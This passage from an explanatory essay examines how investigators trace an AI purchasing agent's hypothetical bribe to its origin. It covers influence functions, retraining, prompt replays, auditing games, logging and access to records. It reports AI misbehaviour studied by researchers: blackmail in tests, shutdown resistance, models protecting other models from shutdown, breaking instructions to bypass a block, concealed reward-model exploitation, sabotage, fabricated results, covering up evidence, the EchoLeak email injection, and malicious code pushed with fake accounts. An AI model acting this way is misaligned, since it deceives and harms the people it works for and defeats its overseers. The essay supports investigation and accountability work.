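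The developer can fairly reply that it collected the text in bulk rather than choosing each document, and that a word list is a crude filter. Removing text about wrongdoing can also backfire. Tice and colleagues found in their experiments that adding good examples worked far better than filtering, and they cite other research in which some exposure to toxic text led to safer models. A purchasing agent that had never read about bribery might not offer a bribe, but it might also fail to recognise one listed as a "consulting fee" on a supplier's invoice. A developer may have been right to keep the novels and court reports in its data, even if one of them contributed to the misconduct.

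Subliminal learning gives the developer another defence, since it could filter carefully and still miss a trait that no reader can see. If courts treated any selection of data as accepting responsibility for what remained, some developers might select less and keep fewer notes about it because, like the manager who told Evans to keep quiet, they would see an advantage in not knowing.

It would therefore be unreasonable to fault a developer just because a harmful text was somewhere in its data, and much more reasonable to ask whether the developer tested what the model had learned. Anthropic discovered that Claude would blackmail people, and reduced the behaviour, without needing to know which stories had influenced the model. Anthropic's results are public, so a developer that now releases an agent trained for safety only in chats can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen trouble.

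A developer has the least excuse for not knowing what its training data might teach when its own models wrote that data. It knows which models they were and can test them as often as it likes before training another model on their output. An operator that fine-tunes a model on letters from an AI service is in a harder position, because it may not know which model wrote them or what that model had learned from others.

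## Which methods can trace a behaviour to its source, and how well do they work?

The most direct way to find out whether salesmen's memoirs taught a model to offer bribes is to retrain the model without them. The laboratory keeps everything else the same, runs both models through the same negotiations and compares how often each one offers a bribe. If the bribes stop, the memoirs as a group were a but-for cause.

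Removing suspected training data and retraining works well when the model is small and investigators already know which data to suspect. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a small model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT", by giving a bonus to some of the attempts in which it wrote "QZXBT". When Nautiyal removed the attempts that had earned the bonus and trained again, the habit became 15 to 35 percentage points less common in three trials. Removing the same number of other attempts changed nothing.

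Retraining a large model to test each document usually takes too much computing power. Each of Tice and colleagues' fairly small models took 20,000 chip-hours to train, so testing a million documents one at a time would take 20 billion. Even *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 chip-hours to check its results by retraining. A laboratory can save time by removing documents in groups, but it needs some idea of which groups to try.

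One retraining may not be enough, because training involves chance. The starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random. Three of Nautiyal's runs differed only in their random seed, yet the finished models showed the habit in 100, 40 and 70 per cent of tests. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, trained 12 models for each selection of data they tested, to average out such differences.

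The sales manager wants to know how this particular model would have behaved without an example, but an average shows only how a newly trained model would tend to behave without it. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) draw this distinction in *MAGIC*. To learn how this particular model would have behaved, the laboratory has to repeat the original training with the same starting weights and order of examples, which it can do only if it kept them.

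Removing the training examples that most obviously teach a behaviour may also leave much of it in place. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that linked pairs such as Warsaw and Poland. Without those sentences, accuracy on facts that the full text mentioned at least ten times fell only from 20.5 to 17.3 per cent. The models could apparently infer many answers from related facts or guess them from general patterns. An AI purchasing agent might likewise work out how to bribe a supplier without having been trained on any account of it.

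### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if it were retrained without a particular training example. Koh and Liang adapted them from statistics to neural networks in 2017. The method calculates the effect of giving one example very slightly less weight in training, then assumes that removing the example entirely would have the same effect on a larger scale.

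For a training example z and a behaviour b, such as the message offering the consulting fee, Sindlinger and colleagues write the formula as:

I(z, b) = ∇L(b)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on a piece of text, which is low if the model is likely to write that text. ∇L(z) is a list of slopes, one per weight, that show how fast the error on the training example would rise if that weight increased. ∇L(b) is the same list for the bribe. The Hessian, H, is a table of how much each slope changes when any of the weights changes, averaged over the training data. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a change in the example's pull on the weights into the distance they would move. The raised T means that the last step is to multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results.

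If the score is positive, giving z less weight would raise the model's error on the bribe and so make the bribe less likely. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated effect of removing z.

A model with one weight, θ, illustrates the steps. Suppose it estimates a number by averaging 1, 2, 3 and 10, so θ is 4. Its error on each number x is ½(θ − x)², which has slope θ − x. For the 10, the slope is 4 − 10 = −6. H is 1, because the slope rises by 1 whenever θ does. The behaviour is the estimate, θ, so its slope is also 1. The predicted effect of removing the 10 is therefore 1 × 1 × (−6) ÷ 4 = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the average of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

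The prediction is too small because the estimate changes faster as the 10 loses weight. If the 10 counts for a fraction w of a normal example, the estimate is (6 + 10w) ÷ (3 + w). Its rate of change rises from 1.5 at full weight to about 2.7 at zero weight, but the prediction uses 1.5 throughout.

With a million examples instead of four, this error would almost vanish for any single example but would still matter for large groups. Among the four, removing both the 3 and the 10 lowers the average by 2.5, but the two predictions add up to a fall of only 1.25. Adding up scores can also hide redundant sources. If the memoirs and a set of court reports could each have caused the bribe alone, both might score close to zero, because removing either would leave the other in place.

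The formula has more serious problems with large networks. It assumes that training has reached a lowest point of the error, where any small change to the weights increases the error. The average has exactly one such point, but a neural network's error has many dips and flat stretches, and engineers usually stop training before it reaches the bottom of any of them. Removing an early example would also change the slopes at every later step, so the model might end up with quite different weights.

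The Hessian is also far too big to calculate. For a model with a billion weights, it would have a billion times a billion entries. Researchers therefore use rough substitutes, and the simplest is to leave the Hessian out and compare the two lists of slopes. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the resulting scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the training data.

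Ilyas and Engstrom found that two leading methods did no better than guessing when they predicted how removing training examples would change a model's performance. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and repeatedly removed a random 1 per cent of the examples. They then compared the actual change in the model's error on exam questions with the change each method had predicted.

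Their own method, MAGIC, did much better, with a correlation of 0.97. It goes back through the training run from the last step to the first, rather than using only the finished model. At each step it calculates how a slightly different weight on each example would have changed the final result, and adds up these contributions. The predictions get worse as more data is removed, because the method still treats effects as linear.

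Explaining a single behaviour with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as the original training. That may be practical for a software company that fine-tuned its agent on a few thousand letters, but not for a laboratory that wants to trace a behaviour to pretraining. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by examining combinations of behaviours together, but the largest language model they tested had 92 million weights.

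### How often the estimates find the right text

Nobody knows the source of most things a model writes, so Sindlinger and colleagues created cases where they did. They removed all the sentences with a certain property from the training text, retrained a model to confirm that it no longer learned the property, and checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences in the full text. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences had the property. For pronouns such as "himself", the best result was 30 per cent.

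Facts were even harder to trace. At most 35 per cent of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the Wikipedia model, about two-thirds mentioned only one part. Very short sentences such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also often scored highly, partly because of how the researchers had scaled the scores. An investigator looking for the source of the bribe might similarly get a list of invoices for steel tubing. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame".

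The results are a little more encouraging for fine-tuning, where there is less data to search. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used a simplified method that can process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight advanced chips. They mixed the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment with secure code that looked much the same, then scored each example by how closely the direction in which it pulled the model's weights matched that of the model's later bad answers. When one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the insecure one scored higher 86.5 per cent of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4 per cent of the time in a Qwen model, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

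Paulo and colleagues tested whether high-scoring examples did more harm. A model they fine-tuned on bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55 per cent. The scores were therefore informative, but most of the misconduct remained without the most influential examples. Training on only 5 per cent of the data produced about as much misconduct as training on all of it, so many different sets of examples could have been responsible.

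Reinforcement learning may be where these scores are easiest to misread. Nautiyal's methods seemed to find the training steps that had taught the model to write "QZXBT", scoring more than four times better than chance. But ranking the steps by how much they changed the weights, without considering the habit, did at least as well as the best method in two of three runs. When Nautiyal tried to pick out individual attempts, the results varied between runs. The software company would therefore be unwise to blame the bribe on one practice negotiation just because it topped such a list.

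Different methods can also give different lists of influential training data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. A laboratory might prefer one that traces the behaviour to the customer's letters, while the customer might prefer one that traces it to the laboratory's pretraining text. Agreeing on the method before anyone sees the results would make this harder.

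### Searching by words and by effect

A simpler approach is to search the training data for text that resembles what the agent wrote. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that matches a model's output to trillions of tokens of training text. If the bribe repeats an unusual phrase from a memoir, this kind of search might find the memoir quickly.

Ordinary text search can outperform influence functions. Sindlinger and colleagues compared them with BM25, a standard way to rank documents by the words they share with a query. BM25 found the right sentences every time for pronouns such as "himself", where the wording alone is enough to identify them, but it did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three grammatical patterns. It would not help trace a preference that had passed from one model to another through lists of numbers.

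Finding matching text also doesn't show that the text had any effect. The agent's phrase might appear in a salesman's memoir, a prosecutor's speech and a company's course on refusing bribes, and a word search can't show which of them influenced the agent.

An engineer can instead look for training examples that push the model towards a particular trait. She records the model's activations while it behaves dishonestly and while it behaves honestly. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, often called a persona vector. For each training letter, she compares the activations for the letter as written with those for the reply the model would have given by itself. If the letter's activations lie further along the dishonest direction than the reply's, training on the letter will probably make the model more dishonest. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from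 Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this method can catch examples that ordinary content filters miss.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found in *Concept Influence* that such shortcuts often worked about as well as influence functions at identifying data that caused emergent misalignment. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. An even simpler version, which leaves out the model's own reply, took 57 seconds. But half of the examples in these datasets were deliberately bad, whereas the furniture firm's software company would probably be searching for a handful of dishonest letters among thousands of proper ones. The company would also have to choose a trait to look for in advance, and "dishonest" might not be the trait that led to the bribe.

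### Replaying the negotiation with one change

If the suspected cause is in the agent's instructions rather than its training, the firm can test it without retraining the model, by running the same negotiation many times with and without the suspicious line. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, an account of several such investigations, recommends reading the model's chain of thought for ideas about the cause and then testing them by changing the prompt or the environment. It reports that these changes were by far the most effective method the researchers used.

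*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a blackmail test in which Hopman and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.1 with and without a prompt instruction to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. The model resorted to blackmail in 86 per cent of runs with the instruction and 18 per cent without it. If the instruction never prevented blackmail, then 68 of every 86 blackmail cases that occurred with it, or about four in five, would not have happened without it. We cannot tell whether any particular case was one of the 68.

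In another case, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown during a task, behaviour that looked like self-preservation. The model's reasoning suggested that it was wrongly treating the task as more important than the shutdown. When the researchers clarified in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared, at least in this setting.

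But changing the prompt doesn't always remove the misconduct. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found almost no risk of scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once prompts stopped emphasising the model's goals. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw models protect other models from shutdown even without that emphasis in the prompts. If the purchasing agent still offers bribes after the firm has removed every suspicious line from the prompt, the firm has good reason to ask how the model was trained.

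Investigators can also vary a suspected cause in steps. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which the model Kimi K2 Thinking was told to make a small change to some software, but existing errors in the code blocked it. In 13 per cent of runs, it broke its instructions to get around the block instead of fixing the errors. The researchers suspected that it was avoiding work, so they reduced the number of errors, and the workarounds became steadily rarer. The furniture firm could similarly ask for discounts of 2, 5 and 8 per cent and check whether bribes become more common as the target gets harder.

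The same approach works on the model's own reasoning. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had models continue a chain of thought many times from different points to see which sentences changed what the models did next. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether a model resorted to blackmail. So even if the purchasing agent wrote that it was offering the fee because the supplier expected one, an engineer should check whether it would have made the offer anyway.

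In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of investigation. Their system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers, then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each case, changing the prompt and collecting 30 new answers each time. They used the results to test tools that read a model's activations, including the kind that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed. An AI agent tried to predict whether a given change to the prompt would affect the behaviour, and it did no better with any of the tools than by just reading the transcript.

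This weakens the case for using such tools to explain why a model did something, at least when an engineer can run the experiment. But most of the behaviours in the test were simple, such as coding mistakes. The tools may be more useful for detecting information that a model contained but did not output, and when nobody can recreate the original conditions.

Long tasks are especially hard to recreate. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the action a web-browsing agent had originally chosen and ran the agent again. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28 per cent of the time, and the two runs were often on quite different pages. If the purchasing agent gets a different reply from the supplier in the second run, any change in its behaviour might be due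 to the reply. An engineer can limit this problem by replaying only the step at which the agent wrote the bribe, with everything before it unchanged, but she then learns nothing about how the negotiation reached that point.

### Looking for an objective that somebody hid

In all these methods, the investigator starts with a behaviour or a suspect. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find out what was wrong with a model without either. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to identify that objective.

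The objective involved the reward model, the program that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. To create it, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Anthropic's researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make it exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. In a replication using an openly released model, the finished model also exploited biases left out of this later training. It had apparently learned to seek high scores from the reward model in general, rather than only to exploit the biases it had practised on.

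The teams could test the model's behaviour, examine its activations or analyse its training data, though not every team had all of these options. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that several teams found the objective, but that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data. The team without them failed. However, this result comes from one team and one model, and some teams may have been more skilled than others.

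Questioning the model had limited success. When the original researchers asked it to write the user's side of a conversation, it revealed information about the biases in 1.2 per cent of samples. When they asked it to continue a text about an AI assistant's strange behaviour, the figure was 11.4 per cent. Both methods essentially failed on the copy after its makers had trained it to resist interrogation. The original researchers also found an internal feature that was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it read the synthetic documents. A link like this could lead an investigator from a behaviour to the text it was learned from, but the researchers already knew what they were looking for, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team that didn't.

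*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* argues that human teams are a poor way to compare methods, partly because people can't repeat an auditing exercise once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) instead give an AI investigator 56 models that cover 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The investigator can make ten guesses about each model and succeeds if any of them is right.

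It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent by having another model write many openings for the target model to continue. Tools that examined the model's activations helped in some cases, but one designed to push the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3 per cent. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were much easier to investigate than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour itself, so the purchasing agent would be harder to investigate if it had learned from letters.

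A tool could produce useful evidence without leading the investigator to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often used a good tool only five or ten times before returning to conversation, followed false leads, or saw the hidden behaviour and mistook it for an ordinary quirk.

Human judgement still seems to help. In another game, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor correctly classified all five within two hours, with the help of about 2,100 transcripts from an automated system. The system's summary pointed to only one saboteur. The system had flagged clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but averaging the scores obscured it among thousands of less serious problems.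 The game was fairly easy because the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

The furniture firm, by contrast, already knows about the bribe. An audit might show whether the agent offers fees only to certain suppliers, or whether bribery is part of a wider habit of pleasing whoever set the target. These games do not test whether anyone can find out who gave the model its objective.

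### When several agents worked on the order

Suppose the purchasing agent is a team of four agents. One reads the mail, another plans the negotiation, a third writes to suppliers and a fourth checks the messages. The third agent wrote the bribe offer, but it may only have followed the plan. The plan may have relied on a summary in which the first agent wrongly reported that the supplier expected a fee.

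Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could read the log of a failed task and identify both the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error. The model either read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the remaining log contained the error. Halving a log of 64 steps takes only six decisions, but one wrong decision early on sends the rest of the search to the wrong part of the log. Zhang and colleagues say the errors are often subtle and take people considerable effort to find. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) cites one later system, RAFFLES, as another attempt to attribute faults by having a model reason about them.

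Investigators use these methods to find out why a task failed, which may be the wrong question in a case of misconduct. If the supplier had accepted the fee, the firm would have got its discount and the log would have recorded a success. The investigator would instead have to ask which step made a bribe likely, and a model's answer to that is only a hypothesis. To test it, an engineer could replace the first agent's summary with an accurate one and run the later steps again. If the bribes stop, the inaccurate summary was a but-for cause, and she can investigate why the first agent misread the mail.

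### Which method suits which origin

The best test of an explicit instruction is usually to replay the run without it, since this takes little compute and changes the suspected cause directly. If somebody hid the instruction in fine-tuning examples, the software company can use influence scores or persona vectors to find suspicious letters, then repeat the fine-tuning without them. It should use the scores only to choose what to test, because none of them is accurate enough to prove the cause.

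When an innocuous instruction leads to misconduct, tracing the cause takes two investigations. Replays can show how much difference "whatever it takes" made, but not why the model treated it as permission to bribe. To find out why, the laboratory would do better to compare the scores its reward gave to honest and dishonest negotiations, much as OpenAI compared scores in its goblin case, than to rely on methods that failed Nautiyal's checks. It could then repeat the reinforcement learning with a corrected reward, if it can afford to.

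To test whether the agent picked up the habit by reading emails in the firm's mailbox, investigators would need the same kind of replay, with the emails removed. If the habit came from pretraining, experiments like those of Tice and colleagues can show that a broad category of text influences behaviour, but no current method can reliably identify the individual pages responsible in a model as large as the agent's.

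Even a method that could trace misconduct to particular training examples would not identify anyone who deserved blame. Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples differ from one model to another, so a letter could be a major cause of misconduct in one company's agent and make almost no difference in a competitor's, though its author had done the same thing in both cases. Reddy and colleagues found arithmetic word problems among the examples that their method had removed as most likely to make models unsafe. The author of a word problem about sharing apples could therefore rank above a contractor who had knowingly written letters about invented rival offers.

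## What must developers and operators hand over?

An investigator can trace misconduct only if somebody gives her the records, and no single company has them all. The furniture firm has the mailbox, the buyer's messages and its own part of the system prompt. The software company has the code that combined them, and the laboratory has the model's weights and training data. The sales manager has one email. The records the investigator should ask for depend on which possible origin of the misconduct she is testing.

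| Origin | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would rule it out | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | An order to offer fees in something the agent read before the offer, or in its fine-tuning examples; far fewer bribes in replays without the order | Complete copies of what the agent read and of its fine-tuning data, with no such order in either | Operator and software company: prompts, edit histories, messages, memory. Whoever fine-tuned the model: the examples |
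| Innocuous instruction | Fewer bribes in replays with clearer wording; reward definitions and scores that favoured dishonest negotiations | Equally common bribes under neutral wording; messages in which the instruction's author asked for bribes | Operator: the wording and what its author meant. Laboratory: rewards, scores and the exact model version |
| Passive observation | An email or saved note about favours, and fewer bribes in replays without it; the same habit in other customers' agents; fewer bribes after retraining without a category of text | Equally common bribes without the mailbox and memory, and after retraining without the suspected text | Operator: mailbox and memory. Software company: other customers' complaints. Laboratory: training data and old weights |

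Ruling out an origin is usually harder than confirming it. One line about private fees can confirm an explicit instruction, but the investigator needs everything the agent read to rule one out, and she can't do that if an hour of the log is missing. Replays have a similar weakness, because she has to remove the memoirs and the emails together before she can rule out either.

She should also check whether the offer was a bribe. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that researchers looking into alarming behaviour by AI models have mostly found benign explanations. Perhaps the supplier's price list included a "consulting fee" for technical advice, and the agent put the wrong name beside it. Only the documents the agent had read that day would settle this.

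### What the logs should contain

Ezell and colleagues offer a framework for deciding which records to request. It sorts the causes of an AI incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The framework draws on fields such as aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes that may run from a decision at head office to a pilot's mistake.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next: its training data and feedback, training methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular run. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that an agent thinks as people do.

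The bribe could involve all of these. A reward for low prices would be a system factor, and the email about looking after Pavel would be a contextual one. Treating "whatever it takes" as permission to bribe would be a cognitive error, because the framework counts misreading a user's intentions and misunderstanding the law as failures of decision-making. The categories help an investigator avoid asking for the wrong files, but they don't divide up the blame, because they are meant for finding something to fix.

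An investigator can use change logs for the model and its scaffolding to check for system factors, but these logs don't show what the agent read at the time of the incident. To check for contextual factors, she needs the user's messages and outside documents. Records of the model's chain of thought, its actions and when they occurred are relevant to system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Unless she can rerun the agent, these records are her only evidence of cognitive errors, which is a problem because chains of thought often leave out what influenced the model.

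Ezell and colleagues show how little anyone can conclude about the cause of an AI system's failure without such records. In 2025 security researchers found a flaw, which they called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the prompts Copilot's software built from it, the model's reasoning and the change history of Microsoft's defences.

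Records of tools need similar detail. They should show an investigator how the agent gained access to each tool, since a user might have given the agent a password or the agent might have opened its own account. They should also show what state the tool was in before and after the agent used it. A mail server's log is particularly good evidence that the agent sent the offer, because the server wrote the log independently of the agent.

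An agent's memory should record how each entry has been used, as well as its text. Chen and colleagues distinguish permission to store information from authority to act on it. The furniture firm may want its agent to remember an email about Pavel without turning it into a rule about how to win discounts. Chen and colleagues recommend identifying the exact step at which information took on a new role, so the log should show when the email became a note and when the note became a rule.

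All of this is useless if somebody has altered the log, and the somebody may be the agent. METR's *Updates* lists an October 2026 post warning that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommending that companies protect their monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. An operator can make changes easier to detect by giving every log entry a fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and from the previous fingerprint:

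fingerprint₅ = hash(fingerprint₄, entry₅)

Each log entry can be given a fingerprint, or hash, calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Altering a single letter in entry 5 then changes its fingerprint and all the later ones. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so the operator should send the latest fingerprint to an outsider every day. The outsider can then detect an alteration without ever having read the log. The method can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything.

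Text logs take up little space, so storage is a weaker objection to keeping them than companies might suggest. Suppose the purchasing agent reads and writes a million tokens a day. At about four characters each, that is 4 megabytes of text a day, or roughly 1.5 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Saving the model's activations would take far more space. A model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers, generates 2 megabytes per token, or 2 terabytes a day.

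The software company doesn't need to save the activations if it keeps the text and the laboratory keeps the weights. An engineer can later run the recorded text through the same model and recalculate the activations almost exactly. This avoids the chance differences that arise when a negotiation is repeated, because the model doesn't generate any new text.

Privacy is the more serious objection. Six months of a department's email will include salaries, illnesses and jokes about the managing director, and most of the senders have nothing to do with the bribe. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details from incident reports and replacing users' names with codes, while keeping the full records for investigators who need them. But if the furniture firm redacts its own email, it might remove the one message that incriminates it. An outsider with a duty of confidentiality could search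 the mailbox on the firm's premises and copy only the messages that mention suppliers, payments or favours.

Companies also protect privacy by deleting records quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Approved customers of Anthropic or OpenAI could arrange for the company to keep nothing. The sales manager complained the same day, but if the supplier's auditors had discovered the offer in the autumn, the laboratory would probably have already deleted its copy of the spring negotiation.

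Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. They would also keep logs longer when an agent handles money or has access to a user's accounts, even if nothing has gone wrong. A purchasing agent qualifies because it handles money. After a complaint, the sales manager's lawyer could also ask a court for a preservation order, which forbids a company from deleting specified evidence. An order covering one agent's negotiations over two weeks would intrude on far fewer people than one covering everything the laboratory's customers had written.

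### Access to the model and its training

Investigators can't tell from logs alone how the agent would have behaved with different instructions or training. In July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed a way for outsiders to investigate such questions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a plan in which AI companies would keep a systematic record of incidents where agents defied their users or developers. Independent researchers would lead the investigations of the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at four companies, including some in which agents had fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

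The researchers would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. They would also test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded this kind of behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. They would also assess whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause or only correct this instance of the behaviour.

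To answer these questions, METR wants outsiders to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need permission to interview staff, and either complete transcripts or the environments in which the agents worked. METR also wants them to run classifiers over the training data and, in the most thorough investigations, to commission ablations.

A classifier here is a language model that checks whether each training example has a given feature, such as the buyer offering someone a personal payment. It could count how often the purchasing agent offered bribes in training and how often those bribes earned a high score. These counts also bear on fault, because a laboratory that had rewarded thousands of bribes would struggle to claim that the next one was unforeseeable.

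The counts need checking, though. Suppose 100 of a million practice negotiations include a bribe. A classifier that finds 95 per cent of the bribes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest negotiations will report about 95 real bribes and 10,000 false ones. Unless somebody reads a sample of the flagged negotiations, the laboratory will seem to have trained its model on bribery a hundred times more often than it did.

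METR's questions also go no further than the training run. To trace the misconduct to a person, an investigator would need to know who designed the reward, who approved it, and whether anybody looked at the high-scoring negotiations before the laboratory released the model.

Access to the finished product is a poor substitute for information about how it was designed and trained. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* reports that outside researchers often can't draw conclusions from their experiments, or even form hypotheses, because they lack this information. If the agent offers bribes in 3 per cent of replays, an outsider who knows nothing about its rewards can report the behaviour but has little idea where to look for the cause.

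Developers object that their training data and reward designs are trade secrets, and a rival could indeed learn a lot from a reward definition in a public court file. But secrecy can leave readers unable to check a report's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was at least allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

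Readers of a review need to know what the reviewers saw as well as what the company removed, because a report without redactions isn't necessarily more open. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only its internal report and not the evidence behind it.

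One remedy is a neutral expert appointed by a court or chosen by both sides. She could examine the laboratory's records in confidence and answer a narrow question, such as whether the training reward gave higher scores to negotiations that included personal payments. The sales manager's lawyer would learn the answer without seeing the reward itself. Both sides should agree on her question and method before she starts. They would still have to trust her competence, and few people understand frontier models well without having worked for a company that makes them.

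Security is a separate worry. Stolen weights could let somebody run the model without its safeguards, and the transcript of a successful hack may contain instructions for repeating it. Attackers can also target investigators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators work at the developer's offices, or through an interface that exposes some of the model's internal workings without letting anyone copy the model. On-site work protects secrets well, but it lets the developer decide which machines the investigators use and how long they stay. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for instance, is based on six days of work at OpenAI.

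Such work can also be expensive. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, puts the cost of the AI those investigators used at an estimated 400,000 dollars. That is too much to spend on investigating a 4,000-euro bribe. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. For the furniture firm, a narrower investigation might mean searching the prompts and the mailbox, then running a few thousand replays, and making a request to the laboratory only if those steps failed or if other customers had reported the same thing.

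### What the staff knew

To judge fault, the investigator should also ask for earlier warnings, such as complaints from other suppliers, failed tests, bug reports and employee messages raising the problem. A company that hands over only its official test results would leave out warnings like the one Evans gave his manager at St George's, or the expert testers' doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o.

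Interviews can supply information that the files don't contain. The edit history may show that the head of purchasing added "whatever it takes" in January, but not that she did it because the finance director had threatened to replace her team with a cheaper agent. Engineers can explain why they chose one reward over another, or which alarms everyone had learned to ignore. Memories fade and people protect themselves, so the investigator should interview them early and compare their accounts with messages from the time.

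Some of them may refuse to answer because they could incriminate themselves. If the head of purchasing had wanted the agent to pay bribes, she could go to prison for answering truthfully. This objection protects people better than companies. In the United States, for example, a company can't use the constitutional right against self-incrimination to withhold its business records, though its employees can refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them personally. So the prompt history would usually be available even if its author stayed silent.

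Aviation partly solves this problem by keeping accident investigation separate from punishment. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can still use its investigators' factual findings. People may speak more freely to an investigator whose conclusions can't be used against their employer. A similar arrangement for AI would probably reveal more about causes. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty about liability now discourages companies from documenting incidents at all. But such an arrangement would do little for the sales manager, who wants to know whom to blame. If investigators promise confidentiality, somebody else has to be able to get the logs and question the witnesses.

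### When four companies hold the records

Even willing organisations may each be able to investigate only their own part of an incident. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI, which had run the test, and Anthropic, which had trained the model, then analysed its behaviour separately.

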